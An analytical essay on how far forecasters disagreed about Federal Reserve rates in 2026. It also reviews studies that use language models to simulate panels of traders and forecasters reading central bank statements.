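The third figure includes disagreement between firms as well as each firm's own uncertainty. The fourth comes from the Federal Reserve (2026), which calculated the root mean squared error of short-term interest rate forecasts published between 2006 and 2025. Those years include the financial crisis and the interest rate increases of 2022, so 0.7 may be too high for an ordinary year. For the end of 2027, the same calculation gives an error of 1.8 percentage points.

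The risk of a rate rise then grew, but the quartiles did not change. In June, the firms saw a 10% chance that the rate would be higher after the July meeting. In July, they saw a 34% chance that it would be higher after the September meeting, which was about as far ahead.

Analysts also unanimously expected policymakers' median interest rate projection for the end of 2026 (the median dot) to be 3.625%, according to MNI (2026), but it was 3.75%.

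### The same standard deviation as a year earlier

Basis Point Insight's *Fed Holds Rates, but Warsh Debut Delivers Hawkish Reset* lists all 18 June dots for the end of 2026. Eight policymakers marked 3.625%, which meant no change, and one marked 3.375%. Of the nine who wanted a higher rate, three marked 3.875%, five 4.125% and one 4.375%. The mean is 3.83% and the standard deviation is 0.267 percentage points.

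The dots of June 2025 for the end of that year had a standard deviation of 0.267 points too. At that time the policy rate was 4.375%. Seven policymakers wanted to leave it there, two wanted one quarter-point cut, eight wanted two and two wanted three. Splitting the variance by direction, as before, gives these results:

| | June 2025, for the end of 2025 | June 2026, for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
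| Policy rate at the time (%) | 4.375 | 3.625 |
| Mean dot (%) | 4.06 | 3.83 |
| Standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Variance between groups | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Variance within groups | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Policymakers for up / hold / down | 0 / 7 / 12 | 9 / 8 / 1 |

In 2025 the committee was divided between cutting and waiting, and in 2026 mostly between raising and waiting. The standard deviation can't distinguish these divisions, and neither can the variance split, since more than 80% of the variance lies between the groups in both years. The mean and the number of policymakers in each group show the difference. They also show that hardly any policymakers were divided between cutting and raising, as Citi's forecast and the highest dot were. Without the single dot at 3.375%, the standard deviation would still be 0.25.

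The committee's projections for the end of 2027 were split between higher and lower rates. Continuum Economics counted eight dots above 3.625%, two on it and eight below. The Chinese commentator 坦途宏观 (2026), in *6月FOMC*, counted only six policymakers who projected a higher rate. The published table gives the highest and lowest dots and the fourth from each end. If all the dots are on the usual quarter-point steps, these values put the standard deviation between 0.35 and 0.52 percentage points, whichever count is used.

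By Continuum's count, at least seven policymakers wanted a lower rate by the end of 2027 but not by the end of 2026. Some of them may have wanted to raise rates first. A policymaker who wanted one rise in 2026 and two cuts in 2027 belongs to the "up" group for the end of 2026 and the "down" group for the end of 2027, so the head count, like the standard deviation, depends on the horizon.

The June vote did not reflect the disagreement about future rates. *Today's FOMC statement* (Luskin, Demas and Warren, 2026) shows that four of the 12 voters dissented in April. One wanted a cut, and three objected to wording that hinted at future cuts. In June, Warsh's committee removed that wording and voted 12–0 to hold (Federal Reserve, 2026). The policymakers agreed on that day's rate but still differed about later ones, which the removed wording had addressed.

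### The outlook or the new chairman?

Forecasters in June could disagree about inflation and growth, or about how a committee led by Warsh would respond to them. Analysts were already considering the second possibility before his appointment. In December 2025, investors expected three quarter-point cuts in 2026, while the median dot showed one. Cooper (2025), in *MNI Fed Preview*, attributed part of this gap to the prospect of a chairman who favoured cuts, which President Trump had made a condition of the job. Several analysts expected no cuts until the new chairman arrived, so their forecasts depended less on economic data than on who would be in charge.

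Forecasters still disagreed about Warsh in June. Some firms in the New York Fed's survey expected him to sound neutral about interest rates at his first press conference, while others expected him to lean towards lower rates.

The split in the dots, however, can't be due to Warsh's preferences, because he submitted no dot. Uncertainty about the new chairman could widen the spread of private forecasts but should have had little effect on the 18 dots, which show the rate each policymaker thinks appropriate. If he favoured lower rates than most of his colleagues, as Continuum Economics suspected, the dots also slightly misrepresented the committee's views.

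The remaining possible explanations are differences in policymakers' economic outlooks and in their reaction functions. Excluding the three highest and three lowest projections, forecasts for 2026 ranged from 3.2% to 3.5% for core inflation and from about 3.6% to 4.1% for the policy rate. The version of the Taylor rule in the Federal Reserve's July report raises the policy rate by 1.5 points for every extra point of inflation, so a 0.3-point difference in inflation forecasts would produce a 0.45-point difference in rates, almost the whole range. But if the central bank closes only a tenth of the gap between the current rate and the rule's rate each quarter, as in the earlier example of gradual policy, the difference after two quarters is 0.09 points, less than a fifth of the range. The published figures therefore don't establish whether outlooks or reaction functions account for more of the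 range.

The individual answers stay confidential for five years, and even then they might be hard to interpret, because policymakers base their economic projections on the interest rate path they favour. Someone who wants two rises may project lower inflation because of those rises, which would make the outlook seem less important than it was.

The agreement with Iran came the weekend before the meeting, and 坦途宏观 suggests that some policymakers may have calculated their projections before it, when oil was more expensive. If so, some of the disagreement could reflect how recent each policymaker's information was.

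The change between March and June is easier to explain than the split. Duke University (2026) asked former Federal Reserve officials and staff what policy rate would be appropriate, which should not depend on the new chairman's views. Their answer for the end of 2026 rose from 3.60% in March to 3.84% in June, while their forecast for core inflation rose from 2.8% to 3.2%. The worse inflation outlook was therefore probably enough to raise the rate by about a quarter of a point.

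The surprise in the median dot supports the same conclusion. The firms in the New York Fed's survey had expected policymakers' median projection for core inflation in 2026 to be 3.0%, but it was 3.3%. That underestimate alone could explain why they also underestimated the dots.

No published figures show how much of the disagreement among private economists is about the outlook and how much is about the reaction function. Hodge cited both weak consumers, which are part of the outlook, and reluctance to fight supply-driven inflation, which is part of the reaction function. The New York Fed could test this better because it collects forecasts of inflation, unemployment and the policy rate from the same firms. But it publishes only summaries, and the June questionnaire did not repeat the question from 2022 and 2024 about what rate respondents would expect under given economic conditions.

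Citi's later change of mind does not settle the matter either. *Fed expected to hike again next week* (Mark, 2026) reports that by December Citi expected rises in December and January. Warsh was chairman throughout, so the change could reflect the inflation data, but it could also reflect what Citi had learned about his committee. He had not yet made a rate decision when Citi forecast three cuts. The September rise, made while much of the inflation was still blamed on energy, gave forecasters some evidence of how the committee would react.

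### Autumn: agreement about December, disagreement about what comes next

Forecasters quickly came to agree on a December rate rise. All 100 economists Reuters polled between 16 and 20 October expected a rise at the December meeting, while 94 expected no change later in October. In September, fewer than half had expected a December rise, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Poll Finds All 100 Economists Expect December Fed Rate Increase* (2026).

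In November, all 101 respondents expected a quarter-point rise in December, but they disagreed about what would follow. EconoTimes' *Economists Split on Whether Fed Rate Hikes Continue After December* (2026) reported that 56 expected it to be the last and 45 expected at least one more. By early December, all 93 economists in the latest poll expected the rise and nearly 60% expected another early in 2027, according to Mark.

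The head counts are enough for a rough calculation of dispersion, using the earlier formula for a panel split between a quarter-point rise and no change:

| Poll | Rise in question | Economists who expected it | Dispersion (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | December 2026 | fewer than half | about 12 |
| October | December 2026 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| November | December 2026 | 101 of 101 | 0 |
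| November | at least one more after December | 45 of 101 | 12 or more |
| December | another early in 2027 | nearly 60% | about 12 |

The September figure is 12 basis points for any share between about 35% and 50%. The November figure for later rises is a minimum, because some of the 45 may have expected two or more.

By November, the economists agreed on where interest rates would be at the end of 2026 but were still divided about the spring of 2027. Dispersion in the end-2026 forecasts fell to about 6 basis points in October, assuming that the six economists who did not expect a hold that month expected an extra quarter-point rise, and to zero in November. An analyst who followed only those forecasts might have concluded that uncertainty about the Federal Reserve had gone. Someone who followed the forecasts for spring 2027 could have seen dispersion stay at around 12 basis points and concluded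 that nothing had changed.

Economists were probably divided about the end point before they agreed on the direction. In November, EconoTimes described the share who thought December would be the last rise as largely unchanged from the month before. So economists in the October poll already disagreed about the terminal rate, although they were unanimous about the December meeting. The September split may also have been about the terminal rate, since an economist who did not expect a rise in December might have thought that the September rise would be the only one. Such an economist might instead have expected the next rise in 2027, which is a view about pace. By September, probably few still expected the cuts that Citi and Natixis had forecast in June.

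Between November and December, the majority came to expect another rise, but dispersion barely changed. In November, 45% expected at least one more rise at any time after December. A month later, nearly 60% expected one in the first few months of 2027 alone, so the share expecting another rise had grown by at least 15 percentage points. The formula gives 12.4 basis points for the first split and 12.2 for the second, because a panel divided 45 to 55 is about as dispersed as one divided 60 to 40. A separate poll, reported on 8 December in International Business Times' *Market Observers Expect the Fed to Hike Rates on Wednesday* (2026), found that two thirds expected another rise in January or March, which would give 11.8 basis points.

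The poll's results also depend on who is on the panel. Most primary dealers in the November poll expected at least two more rate rises, in line with market prices. A poll of dealers alone would have shown a higher expected terminal rate and perhaps less disagreement about whether rises would continue.

A quarter-point rise in December was not certain, despite the economists' unanimity. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller had said he could consider a half-point rise if monthly core inflation stayed around 0.3% or higher. EconoTimes' *Reuters Poll Finds All 101 Economists Expect December Fed Rate Hike* (2026) reported an October figure of 0.3%, which came out on 10 November, after the economists had answered. The accounting firm RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) said a half-point rise was unlikely but deserved consideration. Economists had agreed almost as closely before the half-point cut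 of September 2024, which most of them failed to predict.

A quarter-point rise on 9 December would take the midpoint of the range to 4.125%. That is 1.25 points above Citi's June forecast, 1.0 above Hodge's and 0.5 above the median firm's in the New York Fed's survey. Six of the 18 dots were at that level or higher. The mean dot would be 0.29 points too low, close to the dots' standard deviation of 0.27, so in this case their dispersion would have roughly indicated the size of the error. The firms' interquartile range was zero and would have given no indication of the half-point error in their median forecast.

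RSM also expected the Federal Reserve to announce the end of the dot plot at the December meeting. Outsiders would then lose their only regular count of how many policymakers favour a rise, a hold or a cut by the end of each year. Without the dots as a common reference, private forecasts might become more dispersed even if policymakers disagreed no more than before.

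## Thirty simulated traders reading European Central Bank press conferences

A central bank can survey forecasters about a statement only after publishing it, when it is too late to change the wording. In *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2026), Collodel, an economist at the Central Bank of Malta, looked for a way to estimate beforehand how much disagreement a statement would cause. He had a large language model play 30 traders who read the transcript of an ECB press conference and forecast market interest rates. His measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the 30 forecasts. The experiment covers 293 conferences from June 1998 to March 2026.

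### How the simulation works

The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives a page of instructions and the whole transcript, including the journalists' questions. It invents 30 traders, each with a high, medium or low aversion to risk, one or two biases (such as overconfidence or herding) and a style of interpretation (such as sceptical or quantitative). For each trader, it fills in a table with the forecast direction and level of three interest rates and the trader's confidence. It invents new traders for every conference. The model writes all 30 sets of forecasts in a single answer, so the later forecasts can depend on the earlier ones.

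The model's answers vary partly at random from run to run, so Collodel simulated every conference ten times, calculated the standard deviation of the forecasts within each run and averaged the ten results. Pooling all 300 forecasts would have counted differences between runs as disagreement between traders.

The traders forecast three-month, two-year and ten-year overnight index swap rates. In such a swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays the average rate on overnight loans to banks over the life of the contract. Because the overnight rate stays close to the ECB's deposit facility rate, the fixed rate is roughly the average policy rate that traders expect over the period, plus a risk premium.

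A swap rate thus reflects the average policy rate over the swap's term, not the rate on a particular date. Suppose one trader expects the policy rate to average 3% in each of the next two years, and another expects 2.5% in the first year and 3.5% in the second. Both would put the two-year swap rate at about 3%, although they disagree about how fast the policy rate will rise and where it will end up.

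### Little disagreement near zero, a great deal in 2022 and 2023

For much of the period when policy rates were near zero, dispersion was below 5 basis points for the three-month forecasts and around 10 to 15 for the longer maturities. Dispersion rose at turning points and in crises. At two and ten years, it exceeded 40 basis points in 2008 and 2009, rose again in the euro area debt crisis of 2011 and 2012, and reached about 60 in 2022 and 2023.

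The low readings resemble those of human forecasters in the same years, and Collodel also attributes them to forward guidance. But the model had an advantage over those forecasters, because its training data run to January 2025 and probably include a great deal written about these crises afterward. It was instructed to use only what was known on the day of the conference, but nobody can check that it did.

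### Direction, speed or end point?

Collodel argues that the peak of 2022 and 2023 came more from uncertainty about the speed, size and end point of the rate rises than from confusion about the direction of rates. The shares of traders who predicted higher, lower or unchanged rates support this, because they broadly follow the ECB's actual policy: tightening before the financial crisis, easing after it, a long hold at the three-month maturity, and rapid tightening from 2022.

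However, he did not split the variance by direction, and the difference between traders who predict a rise and those who predict a fall can account for much of it even when a large majority agree on the direction. A dispersion of 60 basis points is a variance of 0.36. Suppose 90% of traders predict a rise and 10% a fall. If the two groups' average forecasts are one percentage point apart, the variance between the groups is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1² = 0.09, a quarter of the total. If they are 1.5 points apart, it is 0.20, more than half.

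The traders' "direction" also differs from the direction of the policy rate, because the prompt asks whether the swap rate will be higher or lower than before the conference. A trader who expects the ECB to raise rates by two more percentage points should answer "unchanged" if the market expects the same. The basic prompt does not give the swap rate before the conference, so the model has to work it out from the transcript or from memory.

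In the simulation, dispersion was about 60 basis points at both two and ten years. If traders had disagreed only about the policy rate over the next two years, dispersion at ten years would have been about 12 basis points, because those two years make up only a fifth of the period. Taken literally, the result suggests that they disagreed more about where rates would end up, or about the risk premium, than about how fast the policy rate would get there. But the model may simply have spread the numbers more widely for longer maturities, without working out a path for each trader.

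The individual forecasts would allow a better test, because they link each trader's direction and all three rates. If r₂ and r₁₀ are a trader's two-year and ten-year forecasts, the average rate that the trader implies for years three to ten is roughly

(10 × r₁₀ − 2 × r₂) / 8

The dispersion of this number would measure disagreement about the more distant future. Speed and size within the first two years would still be hard to separate.

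### The ECB's surprises of 2022

The ECB did surprise investors in 2022 with the size and pace of its rate rises. In June, it said it intended to raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point in July, but it raised them by half a point. In December, it raised rates by half a point, as most investors expected, but signalled that they still had to rise considerably. Collodel, drawing on the ECB's *Workstream 2* (2025), a report on the lessons of the low- and high-inflation years, describes the December meeting as the largest surprise towards higher rates since the global financial crisis. Swap rates had also become more sensitive to economic news once the ECB gave up forward guidance.

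From March 2023, the ECB explained its decisions using three criteria: the inflation outlook, underlying inflation, and how strongly its earlier rate rises were affecting the economy. Swap rates reacted much less to its announcements during the rest of the tightening.

These events make Collodel's interpretation plausible, but a decision can surprise traders who had all agreed on the wrong forecast. The ECB also announces its decision before the press conference begins, so July's half-point rise was already known, and the simulated traders' forecasts could differ only about what would follow.

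### Comparing the traders with the market

To test the measure, Collodel compared it with the trading range of each swap rate, the gap between its highest and lowest level on the day after the conference. He used rank correlations, which are high if the conferences with the most simulated disagreement also precede the widest trading ranges. He then did the same for five simpler measures of the text:

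| Correlation with the next day's trading range | 3 months | 2 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated disagreement | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Reading difficulty | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Number of words | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Hedging words, such as "may" | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Words for uncertainty and risk | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Words favouring higher rates minus words favouring lower rates | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

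The simulation does clearly better than counting words, especially at ten years. The market data start in 2005, but those for the ten-year swap start only in September 2011, so the ten-year correlation does not cover the financial crisis.

Volatile days tend to follow volatile days, regardless of what a central bank says. The average trading range over the three days before a conference explains 25% of the variation in the range afterwards. Adding disagreement among the simulated traders raises this to 38%. The effect of disagreement is almost the same when each maturity is allowed its own average level.

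The model could have learned from its training data which conferences unsettled markets. Collodel therefore looked separately at the ten conferences from January 2025 to March 2026, which took place after those data end, and found a correlation of 0.43. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because the 30 observations pool three maturities. Longer maturities tend to have both more simulated disagreement and wider trading ranges. If both were always lowest at three months and highest at ten years, pooling would produce a rank correlation of 0.89 even if disagreement and trading ranges were unrelated within each maturity.

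### A trading range is not disagreement

The two-year swap rate may rise 20 basis points in a day when every trader thinks it should, yet hardly move when half want it 20 points higher and half 20 points lower, because their orders may balance. Collodel argues that a wide range shows that traders' valuations differ, and cites earlier work with Kunzmann to rule out other causes such as thin trading.

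ECB press conferences are usually on Thursdays, so the next day's range sometimes includes the reaction to the monthly US jobs report. It also leaves out the first reaction on the afternoon of the conference. The correlations therefore show that the simulated traders' forecasts differ more before volatile days, but not that the model reproduces disagreement among real traders. A more direct test would compare the simulated forecasts with those that analysts give in the ECB's survey after each conference.

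The difference between the two measures also affects their levels. In a sample of 90 conferences, the simulated standard deviation exceeded the trading range by an average of 1.4 basis points at three months, 2.0 at two years and 6.2 at ten years. Collodel then gave the model the trading ranges before and after the previous three conferences. The average differences changed to −0.7, −1.8 and +0.7, and the typical error at ten years fell from 7.0 to 4.1 basis points. The ranking of the conferences changed little.

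It is not clear why the two numbers should be equal. Among 30 forecasts that follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and the lowest is about four standard deviations. The revised prompt also describes the trading ranges as standard deviations, so the model could get closer to the market's level just by copying recent volatility.

### Disagreement by instruction

The prompt tells the model to "reflect diversity in interpretation, risk tolerance, and horizon" and to give every trader a unique rationale, so the forecasts will show some dispersion however clear the ECB is. Only differences in dispersion between conferences can be informative, and these have two possible explanations. The traders' assigned characters may lead them to interpret the same words differently, or the model may estimate how ambiguous the transcript is and then spread the 30 numbers to match.

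Collodel used 30 conferences to try to rule out the second explanation. He first had the model create the traders from the date and the general state of monetary policy, without the transcript. He then gave it the transcript and the finished list of traders. The new measure ranked the conferences similarly to the original, with correlations of 0.82 at three months, 0.75 at two years and 0.53 at ten years.

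This shows that the model does not need to tailor the traders to the text. The disagreement still may not come from the traders, because the model wrote all 30 forecasts in one answer after reading the transcript and could set how far apart they were. The second prompt also required that "not all participants should forecast the same direction or the same rate level". A stronger test would request each trader's forecast separately, without this rule.

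Another of Collodel's experiments makes the second explanation more likely. He had a second model repeatedly rewrite the prompt to raise the correlation with market ranges. The most successful version included an instruction that the spread of forecasts must reflect how ambiguous or surprising the transcript was, and it raised the correlation on conferences held back for testing from 0.47 to 0.57. Later versions, which set numerical targets for the spread or scored several kinds of uncertainty, did worse than the original prompt. Since the simulation worked best when the model was openly asked to rate ambiguity through 30 forecasts, a central bank might get much the same information by asking for the rating directly.

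### How many runs are enough?

Let B be the variance of measured disagreement between conferences, and W its variance between runs of the same conference. The reliability of an average of R runs is

G = B / (B + W/R)

The reliability is close to 1 if the differences between conferences are real and close to 0 if they are mostly noise. Collodel's estimates for a single run lie between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the maturity, and those for ten runs average 0.75. A value of 0.75 for ten runs implies that W is 3.3 times B, so a single run would have a reliability of 0.23.

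In his tests, Collodel compared whole conferences held in different months and years, but he proposes that press offices use the method to compare drafts. Two drafts would differ in only a few sentences, so the real difference in ambiguity would be smaller and the noise just as large. A press office would probably need many more than ten runs to tell which draft was clearer.

The results also depend on the choice of model. Collodel repeated the simulation with versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and the reliability of a single measurement across the three models was between 0.41 and 0.50. Each model's results correlated with market ranges at roughly 0.5, and the average of the three correlated more strongly than any one of them. The models may respond to different aspects of the text, but averaging would also help if they only made different random errors.

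### March 2026: news that was not in the transcript

The last conference in the sample took place on 19 March 2026, during the war on Iran. The simulated traders disagreed considerably, but the trading range was much wider than their disagreement implied, especially at the two- and ten-year maturities. Collodel attributes the gap to a sudden escalation of the war. In his view, the model captured the uncertainty that the ECB's words created but not the uncertainty that came from outside.

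The separation is probably less clean than that. One conference cannot establish it, and part of the simulated disagreement may reflect what the ECB itself said about the war. But the case does show that any measure based on a text can miss a common shock from outside it. A more careful reading of the transcript would not have revealed the escalation. This hardly matters to a central bank choosing its words, because better wording would not have de-escalated the war. But an investor who used the simulation to measure uncertainty about interest rates that day would have badly underestimated it.

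### Are simulated panels as varied as human ones?

Collodel compared his traders with market prices, but other researchers have simulated surveys for which human answers exist. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, imitated the US survey from 1999 to 2023. They collected real participants' education, jobs and employers from public sources, then gave each profile to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, with the economic data available at the time and the previous survey's median forecasts.

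Hansen and colleagues write in a summary of the work that the simulation replicates the dispersion of the human survey, among other properties, but the detailed results are less clear. For the three-month Treasury bill rate, the standard deviation of the simulated forecasts was 0.03 percentage points higher than that of the human forecasts one quarter ahead, and 0.14 points higher four quarters ahead. But these figures seem to pool the forecasts from all the surveys. If so, they mostly reflect how much interest rates moved over 25 years. For example, if the average forecast varies over time with a standard deviation of 2 points, cutting the standard deviation within each survey from 0.40 to 0.10 lowers the pooled figure only from 2.04 to 2.00. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) looked at the individual quarters that Hansen and colleagues show and judged the simulated forecasts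 visibly more concentrated than the human ones in most of them.

When rates were near zero, the median human forecast for four quarters ahead showed rates rising, while the simulated median stayed at the floor until the Federal Reserve began raising rates in 2015. The simulated forecasts were right, but perhaps because the model's training data, which run to October 2023, include what happened. When Hansen and colleagues asked the model to recall past values instead of forecasting them, it did very badly for most variables, but its errors for the bill rate were 9% smaller than those of its forecasts for the current quarter. In 2024, after the training data end, the simulated median missed the bill rate one quarter ahead by 0.37 points and the human median missed it by 0.17, though four quarters are too few to prove much.

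Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, found a much larger gap in dispersion. They gave GPT-4o 2,368 descriptions of economists and other experts, and had it answer 50 rounds of the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters in each role. The typical standard deviations, in percentage points, were:

| | Simulated, next year | Human, next year | Simulated, long term | Human, long term |
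|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Growth | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

In forecasts for the next year, the simulated forecasters disagreed about a sixth as much as the human ones, and in long-term forecasts they hardly disagreed at all. The simulation was still about as accurate as the human panel, and leaving out the job descriptions made no measurable difference to its accuracy. Human forecasters seem to bring different beliefs about the long run to the survey, whereas a single model produces much the same long-run forecast with each of 2,368 job descriptions.

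The design explains part of the gap. Iadisernia and Camassa kept only neutral descriptions, which removed the optimists and the sceptics, and gave every simulated forecaster the same ECB statement and data. Collodel's experiment, by contrast, required the model to make the traders diverse, and they were 60 basis points apart in 2022 and 2023. The two studies used different models and covered different variables, but together they suggest that the amount of disagreement depends heavily on how the researcher asks for it.

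Using several models instead of several characters does not necessarily solve the problem. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score 1,946 conference calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions, for qualities such as optimism and uncertainty. The models often disagreed, but their disagreement did not predict how much analysts' forecasts would differ afterwards or how volatile the share price would be. This does not contradict Collodel's result, because the models were rating texts rather than playing traders, but it shows that disagreement produced by language models can have little to do with disagreement among people.

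Information about real individuals seems to help more. Graham and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play the finance chiefs of particular companies and predict how optimistic each would be about the US economy on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared 6,075 simulated answers with the real people's answers. Within a given quarter, the simulated answers were on average 75% as dispersed as the human ones. The figure was 26% for people answering the survey for the first time, about whom the model had little information beyond their job and company, and 90% when the prompt included a person's earlier answers.

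*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) likewise concludes that simulations are most reliable when they draw on data from the same survey, and that polling many models cannot replace polling real people. Collodel's traders draw on no such data, since the model invents them anew each time. The ECB has the past interest rate forecasts of the analysts in its own survey, so it could have a model play each analyst and then compare the simulated forecasts with the ones the analysts give after the next press conference.
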